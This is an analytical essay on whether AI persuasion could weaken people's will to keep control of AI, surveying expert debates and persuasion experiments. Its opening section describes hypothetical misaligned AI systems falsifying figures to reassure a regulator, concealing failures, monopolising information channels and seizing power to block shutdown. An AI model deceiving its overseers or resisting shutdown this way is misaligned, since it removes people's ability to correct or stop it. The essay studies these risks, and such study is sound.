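False reassurance seems easier to bring about than a change in values. A system can keep the regulator from acting by falsifying one figure she already relies on, whereas changing her values took years of nudging. Training on people's approval also rewards AI systems for concealing failures, but gives them much less reason to make people accept AI control in principle. People have little defence against false reassurance because they are used to trusting what they do not understand. Christiano said in his talk that he could not explain what was happening in an Amazon warehouse, but trusted that someone was running it for goals he liked.

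The hard part is keeping the deception going. Some families of injured patients talk to journalists. Each false figure has to agree with all the others, and a rival company would profit from exposing the fraud. In Christiano's story, the deception lasts only because AI systems control nearly every channel through which bad news could travel. Until AI systems have that control, one credible scandal could lead a falsely reassured public to use its powers. On this view, that makes proposals for independent audits and for tracing where information comes from especially important.

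Changed values would not have to be maintained in the way false reassurance would. In the interview with Filan, Christiano described a separate worry, that AI might alter how people think and talk about what they want until they settle on the wrong thing. Nobody would be outside the system to suggest trying again, because a society that had taken a bad path would be "by construction now happy with where you are". Barnes's worst case in *Risks from AI persuasion* is also permanent, because persuasion becomes effective enough to pass ideologies on almost unaltered. On this argument, only a change in values could end opposition, though false reassurance could delay it for a long time.

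However, even a temporary deception can cause a permanent loss. Christiano told Filan that AI systems might fool people irreversibly, either by hiding the truth forever or by letting people learn it only after they had lost the means to do anything about it. So whether AI systems need to change people's values depends on what the systems gain while people are reassured. If they gain only time, they must keep the reports false for as long as they operate, because the regulator can still suspend them when she learns the truth. If they gain control of the armies and the power supply, she will oppose them again once she learns the truth but will be unable to suspend them.

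## The view that persuasion is a small or secondary danger

Some critics think AI persuasion deserves less attention than it gets, whether it changes people's values or only deceives them. They argue that people are hard to persuade, that aligning AI systems would remove most of the danger, and that the remaining danger is small compared with other risks from AI. A critic can accept one of these arguments without the others. Shah agrees that there are probably arguments that would fool human reasoning, but he put the risk of a catastrophe from AI persuasion at about 1 in 1,000.

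### Why people might be hard to manipulate

Speakers often gain by misleading their listeners. If early humans had believed whatever they heard, liars would have exploited them until it was no longer worth listening to anyone. According to strategy+business' *The evolution of trust*, communication and cooperation would have promptly collapsed. People still talk to each other and mostly benefit from it, so their ancestors must have been fairly good at rejecting harmful messages. Evolution would also have favoured skilled manipulators, so if a simple trick worked on nearly everyone, somebody would probably have been using it for a long time.

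In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive psychologist Hugo Mercier argues that people protect themselves from being misled through what he calls "open vigilance". They weigh cues such as whether a claim fits what they already know and whether the speaker stands to gain from it. The vigilance is "open" because good evidence can still change their minds. Mercier concludes that virtually all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. When people do fall for quack medicine or spread wild rumours, he attributes it to flaws in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

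Dai once held a similar view of human error but replaced it with a gloomier one. Mercier's evidence can't settle which of them is right about AI, because all of it comes from human persuaders. But it does weaken Dai's use of Nazism as an example of successful manipulation. *Not Born Yesterday*, the University of New England's announcement of a talk by Mercier, lists Nazi propaganda among the failures of mass persuasion. The propaganda may have converted few people, while the regime kept power by force and other means.

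*Book Review: Not Born Yesterday by Hugo Mercier* agrees with Mercier that people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests, but is far less convinced by his claim that vigilance makes deception rare and mostly unsuccessful.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes added that deliberate attempts at extreme manipulation have had little success. Her example was MKUltra, the CIA's research programme on mind control, though her impression was that the agency did not run it very carefully. But she also pointed out that brain damage or drugs can leave a person completely convinced that impostors have replaced her family, so people can firmly believe something despite overwhelming evidence against it. Producing a belief of the manipulator's choice seems much harder than producing such a delusion, but Barnes wondered whether the feeling of whom to trust might be similar to these delusions,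 which could partly explain how cults work.

### What human campaigns achieve

Studies of political campaigns also suggest that people are hard to persuade. Barnes cited the weak results of canvassing and a review of research on propaganda and misinformation that found effects of around 1 or 2 percentage points of vote share. Most of the interventions were also small, such as a few minutes of television a week.

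A 2-point shift in opinion could not have led to the repeal of a shutdown law that passed by a large majority. But if AI systems moved opinion by 2 points every year and the changes lasted, the total shift after fifteen years would be 30 points, which could be enough. The size of the danger therefore depends heavily on whether small effects persist and add up. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint on AI and political information, predicts that durable changes in public opinion will remain difficult to achieve at scale, that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that most people will continue to consume relatively little political news.

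Recent elections give this view some support. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay found that generative AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted for 2024, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon explained that deeply held political views are hard to shift and that people are sceptical of political messages. Messages also have to compete for people's attention. Mercier regards misinformation as barely a problem today and unlikely to become one soon.

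Experiments with AI persuaders have produced larger effects than most campaigns. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports shifts of 10 points or more among opposition voters in many cases. Simon cautions that the researchers in one large British study paid people to talk to the AI. Outside an experiment, a persuader must first get people's attention, as PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy* also points out.

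### Whether this evidence applies to AI companions and assistants

An AI companion or assistant already has its users' attention because they open it for company or for help with tasks such as writing a letter. Any influence on their values would come through those conversations. The failure of AI-generated content to swing the 2024 elections is therefore only weak evidence about whether years of such conversations could change people's values.

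Barnes's point that human persuaders have little time with each person is also the main reply to the evolutionary argument, because their poor results may reflect short contact as much as strong defences. Someone who talks to an assistant for half an hour a day spends about 180 hours a year with it, roughly 1,100 times as long as a ten-minute visit from a canvasser. The effect would not grow in proportion, since many couples still disagree about politics after decades together. But our ancestors never had to deal with a companion who was available at any hour and never got bored of them.

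People who dispute this view usually add that AI could tailor its message to each person. This part of their argument is weaker so far. The Decoder reports that experiments found the risk of AI "microtargeting" to be overblown.

Open vigilance might even favour an AI system, because people who are good at judging reliability will come to trust an adviser that is nearly always right. In Mercier's account, unreliable speakers also damage their reputations. A villager who told different lies to different neighbours risked being caught when they compared what they had heard, but the users of an AI companion mostly talk to it alone, and few would notice if it slightly favoured the same view with all of them. Researchers who tested the system systematically might notice, so this advantage depends partly on a lack of such testing.

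### Persuading people against their own interests

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, and think people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

One criticism of existing experiments is that participants lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one evaluation, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. Others gave a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. We may learn little from such results about whether AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

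*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published a year later, calls the prediction baseless and says that events are already proving it wrong. Its evidence includes an experiment in which GPT-4 usually did better than humans in one-to-one debates when it had personal information about its opponents. It also cites suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. The debates don't count against Narayanan and Kapoor, because changing one's mind in a debate requires no sacrifice. The suicides and the assassination attempt are more relevant, since people who acted on a chatbot's influence in these cases would have been gravely harming themselves. However, these are a handful of cases among a very large number of users, it is hard to tell how much the chatbots contributed, and the cases don't show that trained humans would have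 been any less persuasive.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, voters could still repeal the shutdown law. A single vote almost never decides a referendum, so a voter who is wrong about repeal is no worse off for her own mistake, even if the outcome is terrible for everyone. *The evolution of trust* makes a similar point about Sasquatch, the legendary ape-like creature. People can safely believe in it because it is entertaining and has no bearing on any important decision they make. Whether humans should keep control of AI matters far more, but people's views on it may have just as little effect on what most of them do in an ordinary week.

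Barnes made a related distinction between beliefs that guide what people do and beliefs they profess mainly to show loyalty to a group. She thought the second kind was easier to change and less consequential. Voting is an exception to the latter point, because people can easily vote out of loyalty. An official who depends on an AI system for her safety would have much more reason to be careful than a voter, so persuading her might be as difficult as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

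### Whether alignment would solve the problem

The second argument is that persuasion is dangerous only because alignment is unsolved. An AI system aligned with its user would not manipulate her if she didn't want it to, and it could warn her about systems that tried. A misaligned system might manipulate her, but one capable enough to remake a whole society's values could probably take control faster by other means, such as hacking or building up economic power. Work on alignment would then deal with both cases.

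Shah defended a version of the view that the danger is small in an online discussion with Dai. He thought an AI system needed only to behave as a well-motivated human assistant would. If the right choice depended on how the system put a question to its user, it could ask how she would like to be asked. His example of a real failure was a crude case of changing preferences, in which a system thinks it acceptable to inject someone with heroin because she will then want more. Shah expected failures caused by a very competent system's lack of knowledge about human values to be unlikely, minor, or manageable by deferring to the user. He later added laws and norms as another remedy.

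Dai asked what such a system should do when a friend sends its user a new moral argument. The friend may be sincere, or a hostile AI may have persuaded the friend and be using him to reach the user. Shah answered that the system should explain the risk, make sure the user understood it and let her decide. Dai thought incautious people would then fall for some of these messages and cautious people would end up isolated, the same problem he saw with filtering out manipulation.

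Shah then suggested that the system could warn her that the message was one-sided, or that a different message would have convinced her of the opposite. Dai replied that such a warning would apply to almost every argument, and that the counterarguments might be just as misleading. Shah admitted that people would be in trouble if the system couldn't even tell what was persuasive, but he saw no particular reason to expect that.

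Dai's other case was a user who asks her AI to make her more faithful to a religion or a cause. An aligned system might help her. Shah did not think it would be hugely terrible if a few people locked in bad values, as long as most did not. Dai expected the practice to spread, because groups reward displays of loyalty and members who held back would lose status. The resulting values could have nothing to do with AI. But if a movement prized trust in AI systems, its members could become hard to talk out of that trust in the same way, without any system misbehaving.

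An AI aligned with one user also doesn't protect the people that user wants to influence, such as the customers a company hopes to turn against regulation. Their own assistants might protect them, provided those assistants were about as capable as the company's and defence was not much harder than attack, which Dai doubts. Barnes came to think her essay had focused too much on whether persuasive AI would arrive before misaligned systems that could plan. She thought the larger risk might come after people had solved alignment in a narrow sense but before they were "philosophically competent" enough to stop persuasion from distorting their reflection.

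The claim that a misaligned system would have faster means than persuasion holds only if it acquires those means at about the same time as it becomes persuasive. Barnes gave a reason to expect a gap of several years. A system can learn to persuade from conversations that last minutes or hours, by imitating skilled humans and learning from people's immediate reactions. Taking power requires plans that work over months, which are much harder to learn to make. During such a gap, persuasion could be a misaligned system's best option. If the gap turns out to be short, the critics are right that alignment should come first.

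### How the estimates of the risk compare

Several people have put rough numbers on the danger. Barnes guessed that the threat from persuasion was "maybe 10x smaller" than the threat from standard alignment failures. In his discussion with Dai, Shah first used what he called "very fake numbers" to compare the value of a little more work on alignment with that of a little more work on AI persuasion. He guessed that misalignment was 100 times more likely than AI persuasion to be an existential risk at all, meaning a threat of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. He also guessed that alignment work was 10 times more likely to be aimed at the right problem, but 10 times harder to produce. The last two guesses cancel, so alignment work came out about 100 times as valuable.

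Dai found the first of these numbers extreme and said his own was between 1 and 5. He asked whether Shah would put the risk from persuasion at only 1 in 1,000 if he put the risk from failures of intent alignment at 10 per cent, and Shah said that was about right. Dai's estimate was therefore the higher of the two.

| Estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Barnes, persuasion as its own problem | The danger from persuasion as distinct from the alignment problem | About a tenth of the danger from standard alignment failure |
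| Barnes, persuasion as a component | Scenarios resembling alignment failure in which persuasion across society plays a significant part | About a quarter of those scenarios |
| Shah, risk | The chance of an existential catastrophe that solving AI persuasion would have prevented, with everything else the same | About 1 in 1,000, against 10 per cent for intent alignment |
| Shah, value of work | The expected benefit of a little more work on persuasion | About a hundredth of the benefit of work on intent alignment |
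| Dai | How many times likelier misalignment is than AI persuasion to be an existential risk | 1 to 5 times |

These figures may be closer than they look. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible futures end in catastrophe because of misaligned AI. Persuasion plays a significant part in 25 of those catastrophes, but in 24 of the 25 the AI would have succeeded some other way. Then persuasion matters in a quarter of the catastrophes, which is what Barnes's second figure measures, but solving it would save only 1 future in 1,000, which is what Shah's measures. Barnes's figure of a tenth is different again, since it may include disasters in which no AI was misaligned.

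Definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement between Shah and Dai. Shah spelled out his measure only after Dai had given his number, so Dai may have meant something slightly different, but the gap between 5 and 100 is large. Dai did not explain how he arrived at his range. Shah gave several reasons for his estimate, one of which was that the danger requires several things to go wrong together. People would have to choose to use AI for persuasion instead of, say, retiring to live in luxury in small communities. AI would have to be better at persuading than at defending against persuasion, or people would have to choose not to defend themselves. The result would also have to be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe.

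He also thought that with similar effort he could come up with 10 to 300 other risks that seemed about as plausible. His measure counts each catastrophe under at most one risk, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The upper limit for each risk is therefore between 1 in 10 and 1 in 300, depending on how many there are, and the true figure should be lower, because at the limit catastrophe would be certain. This is a useful check on any single frightening risk, though it assumes that the others would hold up as well as this one. Barnes had a similar reservation about her own subject. She thought most past fears about the decline of public reasoning had been wrong, and that new ones should therefore have to meet a higher standard of evidence.

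Before doing his calculation, Shah said that if the result favoured persuasion, he would probably distrust the numbers rather than change his mind. His figure of 1 in 1,000 is therefore best read as a judgment he already held, put in a precise-looking form. He and Barnes also made their estimates before millions of people were talking to chatbots every day.

All of these comparisons use misalignment as the standard, which Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, by which they mean that further research could show the true risk to be zero. They worry more about people who use AI for their own ends, including to undermine democracy. Someone who agrees with them could think persuasion by misaligned AI hardly worth considering and still take persuasion by governments or companies seriously.

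A problem can rank low and still deserve attention. Barnes thought work on persuasion could be well worthwhile if it proved fairly tractable, and expected most of that work to help with alignment too.

Shah's last reason bears most directly on the will to resist. He thought that if AI persuasion ever led to catastrophe, society must have been very bad at coordinating, and some other problem would probably have caused a catastrophe anyway. But persuasion could itself be why society coordinated badly. People who no longer wish to limit AI will not organise against any of its dangers, including those that don't involve persuasion. Shah judged the danger by imagining that someone solved persuasion and left the world otherwise exactly the same, so his measure could miss this kind of harm, which is central to the value-change argument.

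## How persuasive AI systems are and whether persuasion has a low ceiling

People who think persuasion is a small danger expect AI to run into the same limits as canvassers and advertisers. Whether it has depends on which limit they mean: a low ceiling on how far a single message can move someone's opinion, on how far a single conversation can, or on how much control anyone can gain over another person's values. Researchers have measured the first two many times since 2024 but have barely tested the third, which matters most for the value-change argument.

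Most of the experiments follow the same plan. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, read an argument or talk to an AI system about the statement, and then rate their agreement again. A control group typically chats with an AI about a neutral topic instead. An effect of 10 points means people who read the argument or talked to the AI about the statement ended up, on average, 10 points closer to the position the AI was arguing for than the control group. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, led four of the largest studies.

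### A single message

The evidence for a low ceiling is strongest for single messages. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) used 24 language models of very different sizes to write 720 messages on ten US political issues, and tested them on 25,982 people. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their small advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, so making a model larger should add little persuasiveness once it can do both.

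In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message, and that the larger GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. For both models, the effect rose from about 7 points with the message to a little over 10 in conversation.

Some smaller studies found no such advantage. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports two experiments with about 800 Americans each, in which a chatbot was about as persuasive as a fixed text and as people with a financial incentive to persuade. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes another study in which long conversations and tailored messages worked no better than one basic argument. The larger study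 is better evidence, because experiments of Walter's size could easily miss a difference of 3 points, but the difference it found is modest.

### Conspiracy theories and elections

People who believe in conspiracy theories have a reputation for being very hard to persuade. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had such people argue with a chatbot that answered them with specific facts. Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* reported that the participants' belief weakened, and the researchers followed up with them for two months.

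In a later experiment, the chatbot's arguments also reduced belief in conspiracy theories when people thought they were talking to a human expert, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). This counts against the explanation that people had deferred to a machine they thought was neutral. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, have since applied the method to theories about events that are still developing.

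AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that people are not inherently less susceptible to AI that misleads them than to AI that informs them. However, large changes of belief were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Telling the model to use only accurate information also made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one leading model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them.

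Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested chatbots on voters in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each chatbot argued for one of the two leading candidates. The US experiment had 2,306 participants, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), and the conversations lasted about six minutes. Brewminate reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump supporters almost 4 points towards Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris supporters just over 2 points towards Trump. According to a summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

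These effects were larger than those of typical television advertisements. The shifts of 10 points or more that Waldron described among opposition voters came from outside the United States. The effects may have been smaller in the United States because Americans had been hearing about Trump for nearly a decade and had already heard most of the arguments. If so, the most settled opinions are the hardest to change, and a person's basic values are probably more settled than her view of a candidate.

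### Facts, training and personal details

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* is the most thorough attempt to find out what makes an AI system persuasive. It tested 19 language models on 76,977 British participants across 707 political issues, varying the models' size, training, instructions and information about the participant. The average effect was 9.4 points. The most persuasive combination of these factors had an effect of 15.9 points overall and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

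Persuasiveness rose slowly with model size. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.6 points. On that trend, a developer would need about two million times as much computation to gain another 10 points from size alone. Among commercial models, size had no reliable relationship with persuasiveness.

Post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on text, made more difference. Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, were about the same size, but the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. The researchers could not see what OpenAI had changed. They also tried their own method, in which the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one that a second model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small, freely available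 model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone without a large budget could therefore build a chatbot about as persuasive as a leading company's model from the year before.

Personalisation added only 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. The models received the person's explanation of her view and, in some versions, details such as her age, education and party. The claim that fears of microtargeting are overblown rests on these results. They are weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast about models that have interacted with someone for months or years, because such models could learn far more about her than a paragraph and nine facts.

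The model was most persuasive when instructed to present plenty of facts and evidence. That instruction produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the person's own views and listening to them, and moral reframing, which presents a policy as an expression of the person's core values.

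A conversation full of facts persuades people mainly by changing what they believe, so these results fit the false-reassurance view better than the value-change view. The techniques aimed most directly at values were among the weakest, although the models used them to change people's views on policy, not to replace their values.

Greater persuasiveness also came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were mostly accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the figure for that model fell from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. Rand suspects that a model pushed to keep producing facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts making up false ones.

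False claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. So a developer could, in principle, build a model that is both honest and persuasive. But the false claims did not make the model less persuasive either, so aiming for persuasion would do little to make a model honest.

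### AI against expert persuaders

The result Clark called definitive comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In four experiments, 6,923 people had 18,978 written conversations without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The first three experiments concerned ten British policy proposals, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

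The researchers gave the human side a good chance. They ran a four-round tournament for 1,154 ordinary people and invited roughly the top tenth to take part. They also recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone argued about. The researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation and offered a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

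| Human persuaders | Effect on opinion (points) | Lead of AI over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably beat the AI's average, and adding the canvassers did not change this. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the different groups of human persuaders.

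Forty-three of the debaters then came back for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but their persuasiveness did not improve by a statistically reliable amount. They were 6.0 points behind the AI in the same experiment before the coaching and 4.1 points behind after it.

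The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to reply at roughly their length and speed. The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took a minute and a half, while the unrestricted AI produced 294 words in less than a second. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. In text, at least, the AI seems to have won mainly by saying more in the time available.

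In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Their conversation partner was either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

This meets the definition of superhuman persuasion for one kind of task, a written conversation between strangers about a policy or a small donation. Hackenburg and colleagues note that salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they recruited, and that the AI's lead might not hold against persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. They also stopped both sides from pasting text, so the human persuaders could not use prepared answers.

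Speech might reduce the AI's advantage too, since people can't take in 294 spoken words in a second. There is little evidence on this yet. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), 616 people had spoken conversations with GPT-4o about a contested social and political topic. The model moved opinion towards whichever side the researchers assigned it, though more effectively for one side. The experiment shows that AI can persuade people aloud, but it does not compare the AI with expert humans.

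### How long the effects last

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. People who had discussed policies with an AI had initially moved 12.9 points, and 1.9 points of that remained five to ten months later. The effect of the human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The researchers had planned the main experiments in advance but not this follow-up, so it is somewhat weaker evidence.

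*The Levers of Political Persuasion* found that between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The later follow-up found that about 14 per cent remained, whereas nothing measurable would be left after ten months if the effect kept shrinking by 60 per cent a month. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of an effect fades quickly and a small part fades slowly.

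Critics of the value-change argument can point to the 11 points that disappeared. Proponents can answer that 2 points remained and that people could have another such conversation the next day. None of these experiments tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, a question that research on longer relationships with AI addresses.

### Saying and doing

Someone's answer can move 10 points on a survey scale without any change in what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can change what people do, using 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. An AI spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign, which meant going to a separate website and giving a name and email address. The AI raised the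 share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

Surprisingly, changing minds and changing behaviour seemed to be separate skills. The AI versions that most increased support for a petition were no better than the others at getting signatures. Telling the AI to present facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst ways to get signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

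This makes the other experiments harder to interpret. A large change in stated opinion may lead to little action, but an AI system could also affect a vote without changing anyone's opinion, by getting people who already agree with it to turn out. In the example of the shutdown law, a minority of voters who were fond of their AI companions might have decided the repeal if their companions had urged them to vote and the law's supporters had stayed home.

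The experiment does not show whether AI can talk committed people out of acting, which is more relevant to the will to resist. Signing a petition also takes little effort and carries little risk, and arguments that persuade people to sign might have no effect on an official who could be sued or lose her job for shutting down an AI system.

### From opinions to values

A change in values should have effects that these experiments did not measure. If a voter had really stopped caring whether people govern themselves, she would apply her new standard to cases she had never discussed with the AI. She would keep to it after hearing the other side, and would be willing to give something up for it.

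The closest experiment is *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three young adults, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, rated on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations alongside the other four. The chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below.

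Lenient arguments lowered the average rating from 7.5 to 7.0, and two weeks later it was 6.8. Strict arguments raised the average from 3.2 to 4.4, and two weeks later it was 4.7. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which the researchers took as a sign that participants had not noticed the attempt to persuade them.

The strict result comes from only 26 people. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. The researchers report that they checked for this drift and ruled it out, but having the chatbot push some people away from the middle would have been more convincing. The results also fit a change of mind about particular cases at least as well as a change of values. Participants rated the same cases each time, so the experiment doesn't show whether they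 would have judged a new case differently. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders changed much less consistently, although someone with new moral standards might be expected to revise those too.

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) suggests that people with strong convictions are somewhat harder for chatbots to persuade. Its 336 participants talked to chatbots that argued from a particular political outlook. People with moderate views and an open attitude seemed the most likely to be convinced, and those with more extreme views sometimes became more entrenched. The researchers call these findings exploratory.

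There is little evidence on how much AI systems can change people's attitudes to AI itself. In Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), *DeliberationBench*, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals with one of six leading models. About half of the proposals concerned chatbots, including how human they should seem and what sources they should use. The models were not instructed to persuade, but 44 per cent of the people who discussed the chatbot proposals said that the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.9 for other political topics. These averages count movement in either direction, including from people who just answered a little differently the second time, so they cannot be compared with the effects of deliberate persuasion.

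The researchers compared the changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens hears from competing experts and discusses an issue in small groups. Opinion tended to move in the same direction in both. This is mildly reassuring under the definition of value corruption, since most people would probably endorse a change that resembled the outcome of fair discussion. However, Hewitt and colleagues warn that different processes can produce similar results. Unlike the conversations with AI, the deliberative polls also brought people's opinions closer together.

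Persuasion can change people's support for regulating AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave some of 2,142 Americans a positive written message about AI's effects on the environment, and support for regulation fell. That message changed a belief about a side effect of AI, but nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an AI tries to persuade people that they should not have the power to shut AI systems down.

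### How a small shift could end a majority

An AI system could change the result of a vote without controlling anyone's values. Suppose opposition to AI control, measured from 0 to 100, follows a bell curve with a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 25. If everyone above 50 votes to keep the shutdown law, about 66 per cent of people vote to keep it. If everyone's opposition falls by 10 points, only half do.

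In this example, the majority opposed to AI control disappears without anyone being brainwashed. Someone who moves from 90 to 80 is still firmly opposed, but the roughly 16 per cent of people who started between 50 and 60 are now below 50. These people hold moderate views, and moderates also seem to be the easiest to convince.

The 10-point shift is realistic just after a conversation, but other results make the example less alarming. If we count only the 1.9 points that lasted for months, 63 per cent still support the law. If the conversations reach one person in five and the others don't change, support falls to about 62 per cent, even with the full 10-point shift. A larger majority is also much safer. If three-quarters of voters supported the law at the start, the average would have to fall by about 17 points for it to lose its majority, which is more than the AI achieved in any of the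 expert comparisons.

Getting people to talk to the AI may be the hardest part for a campaigner. Participants in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average, so many of them seem to have found the conversation interesting. But they had already signed up for a paid survey, and *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) points out that unpaid people might not be willing to talk to such a chatbot. Participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes, which might have made them more guarded or more willing to play along. Even an assistant that people already use would have to bring up politics without driving them away.

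The example also leaves out persuasion by the other side. Rival messages are unlikely to cancel out exactly, since GPT-4o was more persuasive when arguing for one side than for the other in *The AI's Poker Face*. If supporters of repeal moved people by 10 points and opponents moved them back by 6, support for the law would fall from 66 to about 59 per cent.

The companies that build the models could give one side a much larger advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that even if both sides have the same access to AI, its suppliers can decide which positions their models will argue for. GPT-5.2's refusal to promote conspiracy theories shows that a company can train a model to refuse to argue one side of an issue. The same method could produce a model that refuses to argue for shutting down AI systems, although there is no evidence that any company has done this.

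People could also resist better than they did in these experiments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a short warning gave participants some protection when they read it before an AI tried to change their views. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A warning about what an AI is trying to do may help more than a label saying only that a message is AI-generated.

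### What the experiments imply about a ceiling

AI has already beaten world champions, but persuasion could still have a ceiling nearby, because the champions were not far ahead of anyone else. After an average of nearly nine years of competition, they moved opinion only 3.6 points more than ordinary people did, and individuals within each group hardly differed. Either one conversation cannot change most people's opinions very much, or all the human persuaders shared a handicap, such as slow typing.

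The results from the slowed-down AI suggest that the handicap was real, but removing it helps only up to a point because people still have to read what the AI writes. The AI wrote roughly 1,900 words per conversation, which would take about eight minutes to read at an ordinary speed, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Reading twice as much text would have taken up the whole conversation. Extra facts also helped less as their number grew. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4 points, so if the same pattern held, doubling the number to 74 would add between 2 and 3.

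Progress seems to have slowed for conversations of this length. The best combination in the experiments of 2024 and 2025 achieved 15.9 points. The newer models in the expert comparison, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged about 13, even though they were given the most effective instructions from the earlier work. This is far from proof, because the participants and issues were different and the 15.9 comes from a small set of conversations selected as the most promising. Still, models improved greatly at programming and mathematics over the same period, and they don't seem to have improved nearly as much at changing someone's mind about policy in a quarter of an hour.

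Modest effects don't prove that persuasion has a low ceiling either. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on immigration with 5,198 people, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no more persuasive than traditional human methods. Within about a year, AI systems were more persuasive than every group of people researchers compared them with, so the 2024 result did not show that AI would stay at the human level.

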